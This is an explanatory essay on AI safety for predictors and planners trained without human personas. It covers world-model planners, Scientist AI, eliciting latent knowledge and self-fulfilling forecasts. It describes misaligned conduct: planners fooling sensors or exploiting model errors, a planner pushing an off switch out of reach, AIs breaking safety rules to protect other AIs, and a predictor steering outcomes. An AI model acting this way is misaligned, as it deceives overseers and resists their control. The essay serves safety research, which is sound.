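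A system that runs a factory must pursue an aim, respond to surprises and weigh one risk against another. A plant manager in a novel does the same, although the manager gives orders in sentences and the system sets valves. The mechanisms a language model uses to portray characters could therefore be useful in a factory, provided that training connects them to the valve controls. Whether the assistant's character survives probably depends more on what people ask the model to do than on how strange its input is. For example, a model that explains a patient's genome in words still has a human role to play, that of a genetic counsellor, while a model that only predicts the next base in a sequence has none.

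### Measuring character before and after

The forecasting studies measured forecast errors, while the safety studies measured conduct after training on text or pictures. A direct test would take an open chat model with a well-established character and measure that character before and after adaptation to purely numerical data. Researchers would record how often the model refuses harmful requests, how honestly it admits mistakes, which tasks it prefers, and where its activations lie along known persona vectors. They would also test its grammar and arithmetic to distinguish a change in character from general damage.

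They would then attach a numerical encoder and decoder and train the whole network on sensor readings, without a word of text. The backbone B becomes B′. Finally, they would put the original text layers back and repeat every test on

U(B′(V(text)))

Training may have changed the backbone so much that the old text layers no longer fit it. If the reassembled model produced nonsense, the researchers could retrain only those layers on neutral prose, such as encyclopaedia articles, before testing the model's character.

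Three comparisons would help to interpret the result. A copy with a frozen backbone would check the procedure, since its character should not change. A copy trained on maths problems, with a similar total change to its weights, would show whether numerical readings do more or less damage than ordinary text. A copy trained on the same readings in random order would show whether the damage comes from learning about the machine or from training itself.

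A character that doesn't appear in these tests may be dormant rather than lost. Researchers could find out by retraining the model on dialogues containing the old Assistant's replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model needs 10,000 such dialogues to acquire the character and the adapted model recovers it after 300. Most of the character would then have survived in the backbone. If the adapted model also needed about 10,000, the numerical training would have erased nearly everything post-training had added.

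A second experiment could test whether the character affects forecasts when the model can't express it in words. Researchers would take two copies of the chat model, make one broadly malicious by fine-tuning, and adapt both to forecasting in the same way. They would then compare forecasts of quantities that matter to people, such as river levels before a flood, with and without a written description of what the numbers mean. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much forecasts differ by chance. If the malicious copy underestimated floods only when the description mentioned a town downstream, its character would have survived the adaptation and affected its forecasts.

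## What takes the place of character selection, and whether the result is safer

A network trained only on river gauges has no character that could bias its forecasts, and none that its owners could select to make it helpful. They can still use it to make forecasts, to work out what else would follow from a hypothetical reading, or as part of a program that searches for actions. The aims that a persona would have supplied must then come from somewhere else.

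### Forecasts and hypothetical observations

The person who uses a forecast supplies the aims. Suppose a flood would destroy $200,000 worth of goods in a warehouse, and moving them costs $10,000. The owner should move them if the chance of a flood is above 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. The network estimates that chance, but the threshold comes from the owner's costs. If a night watchman might be in the building, the threshold should be lower, but the network's output can't alert the owner to that.

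Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a more flexible use in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a predictor's data as the output of "cameras", meaning whatever procedure turned the world into data. A user supplies an observation that hasn't happened. The predictor infers which hidden states of the world would most likely have produced it, and then predicts what else the cameras would record. It can also infer earlier states from later observations. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. A river model could start from a record flood on Friday and give the rainfall that most likely came before it.

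Such an answer doesn't tell the owner what an action would do. Suppose operators open a dam's gates only when the river is dangerously high. A model trained on their records will predict flooding when given a record of open gates, even if opening them always makes the flood smaller. An owner who took the prediction as advice would keep the gates shut.

Very unlikely observations cause a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air in Oslo reaches 60 °C on one day in 10¹², and that a thermometer there breaks and shows 60 °C on one day in a million. Given such a reading, the odds are a million to one that the thermometer is broken. A good predictor will therefore forecast more bad readings rather than the effects of extreme heat.

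Hubinger and colleagues worry that if a user asks a language model to predict a full solution to AI alignment published next year, the most likely author may be a malicious AI that wants to manipulate its readers. They therefore recommend asking only for things that people could plausibly have produced. Trace data can raise the same problem. They point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have come from exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. A market model continuing a run of perfectly timed trades might likewise simulate a trading program. Models trained on river gauge data largely avoid this danger, because the gauges record hardly anything that an AI has done. For the same reason, nobody can get advice from a river model by conditioning it on a brilliant hydrologist.

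### Planning with a learned world model

Developers can get actions from a predictor without having it imitate anyone by adding a planner. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores each result, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

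*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a working system of this kind for a robot arm. The researchers started with a network pre-trained on video, and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings in which people steered an arm remotely. The predictor receives an encoding of the camera image, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the encoding of the next image. To set a task, a person provides a picture of the desired result. If z is the encoding of that picture, the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

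‖P(a₁, …, a_T; current state) − z‖₁

where P is the predicted encoding after the last action and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The planner samples action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The arm carries out the first action, and the search starts again from the new image.

In two labs that didn't appear in the training data, the system grasped a cup in 65% of trials and moved a cup to a new place in 80%. Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials on each task. The training recordings included failed attempts and weren't labeled with the task or whether it succeeded. An imitator would learn to repeat the failures. The world model learns only what happens after each movement, so the planner doesn't copy the aims or clumsiness of the people who steered the arm.

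The picture has to replace those aims, but it leaves out a lot. The score depends only on the predicted final state, so a movement that swings past somebody's face scores as well as one that avoids it. For the object-moving task, the researchers also had to supply two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Nothing in the score corresponds to a refusal, so if the picture shows a hot pan on somebody's hand, the planner will search for movements that put it there.

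Even the choice of encoding affects what the planner pursues. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a place in a maze. If the encoding includes the position of every leg, the planner also tries to match the leg positions in the goal picture, although only the robot's location matters. The team trained a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead and tends to drop details that it can't predict over that time. The robot reached its goal in 73% of attempts with three levels, compared with 18% with one.

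The method works well for legs, but it keeps what is predictable, which may not be what matters. In another of the team's simulations, the higher levels lost track of an object that sometimes jumped to a random place. A small child running around a kitchen might be similarly hard to predict. The lowest level would still represent the child, but the planner compares its plans with the goals using the encoding of the level above, which might leave the child out.

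LeCun's proposal handles values through a part of the cost module that training can't change. This part adds cost when, for example, the agent is damaged or breaks fixed rules of behaviour. A trainable part, the critic, predicts future values of this cost. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, and his company, AMI Labs, lists "controllable and safe" among its aims.

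But somebody still has to write the rules, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a complete specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Its example is an AI with the goal of making deadly diseases less common, which could eliminate them by eliminating all life. A fenced-off robot arm that moves cups needs only a short list, so the problem grows with the range of things a planner can do.

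### Plans that exploit errors

A planner can also fail with a good objective. Suppose that 300 plans all have a true cost of 10, and that the world model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the lowest estimate will have a predicted cost of about 7.1, although it is no better than the rest. Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost therefore favours plans whose costs the model underestimates.

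*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in published world models. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. After 11 rounds of search, 56% of the plans worked. After 30 rounds 39% did, and after 60 only 28%, although their predicted scores kept improving. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

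In the door task, the planner was exploiting a recording error that left some position labels in disagreement with the images. Fine-tuning on corrected labels raised success to 82%. Tian's team reached 76% without correcting the labels, by training a small network to infer how far the agent had moved between two successive predicted states and penalising plans whose movements didn't match. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead proposes retraining the world model on the sequences the planner produces. The penalty and the retraining both make predictions more reliable, but neither improves an objective that doesn't account for the person beside the robot.

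### The case for doing without a persona

Some researchers think the absence of a persona is worth pursuing for its own sake. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human text may also take on human drives, such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even when doing so did not serve the user's goal. No one expects a model to learn such drives from data without authors, such as river gauge readings.

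Bengio's team wants to keep the knowledge in text without imitating its authors. Their design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training, a separate step rewrites most text as a record of who said what. "This car is reliable" becomes "the dealer said that this car is reliable", and whether the car is reliable becomes a latent variable.

Suppose that 60% of a dealer's cars are reliable, and that the dealer praises 95% of the reliable ones and 90% of the others. These numbers are invented. A model that imitates the dealer will call a car reliable with probability

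0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 93%

Somebody who hears the dealer praise the car should put the probability that the praise is true at only 0.57 / 0.93, or about 61%. Scientist AI should answer 61% when asked about the car and 93% when asked whether the dealer would praise it, so it can predict what a liar would say without lying itself. Measurements don't need to be rewritten as somebody's claims, because nobody asserted them. In this respect, a forecaster of physical data already does what Scientist AI is meant to do, but it can't answer questions in words.

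The training must also be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. As janus observed, pre-training already has this property, so it doesn't reward a network for influencing the world. Bengio and colleagues require this property of the whole training process, which rules out, for example, releasing ten versions of a forecaster and keeping the one that performs best in use. If a system needs to act, a separate program proposes actions and the predictor estimates their risks.

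The program blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the increase is

ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 2.3

A limit of 1 would block this answer. People choose the limit and define the harm, so both reflect their values, as a planner's objective does.

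Bengio's team also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof's usefulness depends on these two numbers, which nobody has measured for a real system. The team expects R to be tiny because the harms require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harm.

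The bound doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors, such as a single wrong forecast that leaves a town unprepared for a flood. It also doesn't cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. The rewriting step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. LawZero, the Montreal organisation behind the project, announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Until such tests are complete, the case for it rests mainly on theory.

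### What disappears with the persona

The case for keeping personas is that people already know a great deal about characters. Marks and colleagues argue that developers can predict an assistant's behaviour by reasoning about its motives. For example, an assistant that dislikes harmful requests will probably also dislike being retrained to comply with them. The same reasoning helps developers choose training examples. If they want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, they should train it to say that it can't reveal them, because training it to claim ignorance would teach it to lie. Engineers have no similar intuition about how adding a cost term will change a planner's behaviour.

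Developers can also give an assistant better role models by adding stories to its training data about AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off. This method wouldn't work on a robot arm's planner, which can't learn from stories. If the planner's world model predicts that somebody is about to press the off switch, a plan that knocks the switch out of reach may bring the final image closer to the goal. The system would then resist being switched off, even though it has no wish to survive. The arm in *V-JEPA 2* plans only one short movement at a time, so this isn't a practical worry yet, but engineers would have to deal with it explicitly in a system that planned further ahead.

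Marks's team also expects dangerous behaviour in assistants to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Human text contains many examples of these traits, so researchers can build probes for them and check each new model. But models also learn to represent traits like resentment from that text. A model without personas is therefore harder to check for such traits, but also less likely to have them.

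With a planner, researchers can instead inspect the written objective and pictures of the states it predicts. But the pictures can be misleading. When Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from working ones by their predicted cost, they did no better than chance on the task with the door. Nearly all the failing plans ended in a predicted state that looked as realistic as a real image, so an inspector watching the predicted video would have approved them.

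How much is lost therefore depends on what replaces the persona. A forecaster that isn't connected to other systems needs no motives, so there is little to reason about or audit. Engineers can at least read a planner's objective, although it may be incomplete. The loss is greatest for a network that learns to pursue goals through reinforcement learning alone, as the programs that taught themselves chess and Go did, because its aims would be neither written down nor learned from people.

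### Sensors that show the wrong thing

A network trained on sensor data predicts what the sensors will show, which isn't always what people want to know. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues named the resulting problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Hubinger and colleagues retell their example, in which a camera points at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera, the camera's image stays the same. A predictor might represent the theft internally and still correctly predict an image of the diamond.

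This does little harm while people only read the forecasts and know how their instruments can fail. It becomes serious when a planner chooses actions by their predicted readings. Suppose a tank is overheating. Repairing its pump has a 90% chance of bringing the thermometer to a safe reading, and packing ice around the thermometer has a 99% chance. A planner that scores actions by the thermometer reading will choose the ice, and the tank will keep overheating.

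A second thermometer would rule out this particular trick, and more sensors generally make deception harder, but a sufficiently powerful planner could find actions that fool all of them. Another approach is to train a probe to read the true temperature from the network's internal activity. But the true temperature and the thermometer's reading nearly always agree in ordinary records, so a probe that has learned only the reading would pass the same tests unless researchers have examples in which the two differ.

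Physical data have an advantage here because engine and weather records contain many real sensor faults, and another instrument can often reveal the true value. No comparable instrument can show whether the people in a video are happy or only look happy. But a probe trained on accidental faults might fail when a planner finds a kind of tampering that never happened by accident.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer for Scientist AI. Because the system uses the same language for observed and hidden facts, a user can ask whether the diamond is in the vault instead of what the camera will show. The system must also state the hidden facts it relies on, and its training penalises explanations that don't support the conclusion. The team accepts that this doesn't work for knowledge the network can't express in words. It therefore doesn't help with a forecaster trained only on sensor readings,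 which can't express anything in words.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast of falling share prices can make people sell. Let f be a published forecast, a the outcome if nobody had published one, and b the effect of each forecast percentage point on the outcome:

outcome = a + b · f

The forecast is accurate if it equals the outcome, which happens when

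f = a / (1 − b)

For rain, b is zero, so the accurate forecast is a. Suppose instead that a share would have fallen by 2% without a forecast, and that each percentage point of predicted change moves the price by half a point. The only accurate forecast is a fall of 4%, so an accurate forecaster would double the loss.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate because the forecast itself affects the outcome. If everyone trusts the forecaster, predicting that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while predicting that it will survive keeps customers calm. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast a predictor makes. Hubinger's team fears that an advanced predictor might favor whichever outcome is easiest to predict. They note that very predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

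Training on historical data does not reward a network for making its own forecasts come true, because those forecasts had no effect on the records. It does not reward the network for ignoring its influence either, so Hubinger and colleagues consider it uncertain how a capable model would generalise. The incentive is clearer if a company publishes forecasts from several market models and keeps the most accurate one. A model that caused a crash by predicting it would survive the selection. Consequence-invariance forbids selecting models this way. The practice is harmless for weather models, and a sensible way to find the best one, but not for models that forecast how people respond to weather. A forecast of flood deaths may turn out wrong because it led people to evacuate.

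One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The developers could commit to keeping a few forecasts secret, chosen at random, and ask for each prediction on the assumption that it will be one of them. In the share example, the answer would be a fall of 2%. This removes the incentive to manipulate the price, but publishing the forecast makes it wrong. Hubinger's team is also pessimistic because other predictors may still anticipate a secret forecast, which is a realistic concern in a market full of forecasting programs.

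Bengio's team instead treats publishing a forecast as an action. The predictor estimates what would follow each possible forecast, and a separate program chooses among those that would still hold once published, using written rules that people can check. In the bank example, a rule could favour the forecast under which the bank survives. Through these rules, people openly choose between outcomes that would otherwise depend on an accident of training.

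### Explanations that contain agents

The last danger is malign hypotheses, which came up in the debate about Wentworth's essay. The argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. It gives shorter programs more initial weight, with a program of L bits weighted in proportion to 2^−L. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that some of the explanations with the most weight could contain agents, even if the data are purely physical.

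A program that explains a river gauge's readings directly has to specify the laws of physics and the gauge's location in the universe. Another program specifies a different, simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings work out that somebody might use an ideal predictor for important decisions, and they deliberately produce sequences that match the data it is likely to receive. This program doesn't have to specify the gauge, because the beings find it by reasoning about which data would matter.

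Suppose the direct explanation takes 1,200 bits and the one with the beings takes 1,180. The explanation with the beings then starts with 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight. It would keep this lead until the beings chose to give a false forecast. The argument depends on the two lengths, which nobody knows how to calculate. If the lengths were reversed, the explanation with the beings would have about a millionth of the weight of the direct one, and the beings could hardly affect the forecast.

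The bound from Bengio and colleagues limits how likely training is to produce a predictor that departs dangerously from the ideal answer. It doesn't address Christiano's worry that the ideal answer is itself corrupt. To handle that case, Bengio's team separately assumes that the initial weights are neutral and that the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail.

A real network of limited size would still predict the river directly instead of simulating a universe and its inhabitants. Even an ideal predictor would favour the direct explanation if its initial weights also penalised programs for the time they take to run. The argument is therefore a reason not to assume that unlimited computing power would make a predictor trustworthy, but only a very weak reason to distrust a river forecaster.
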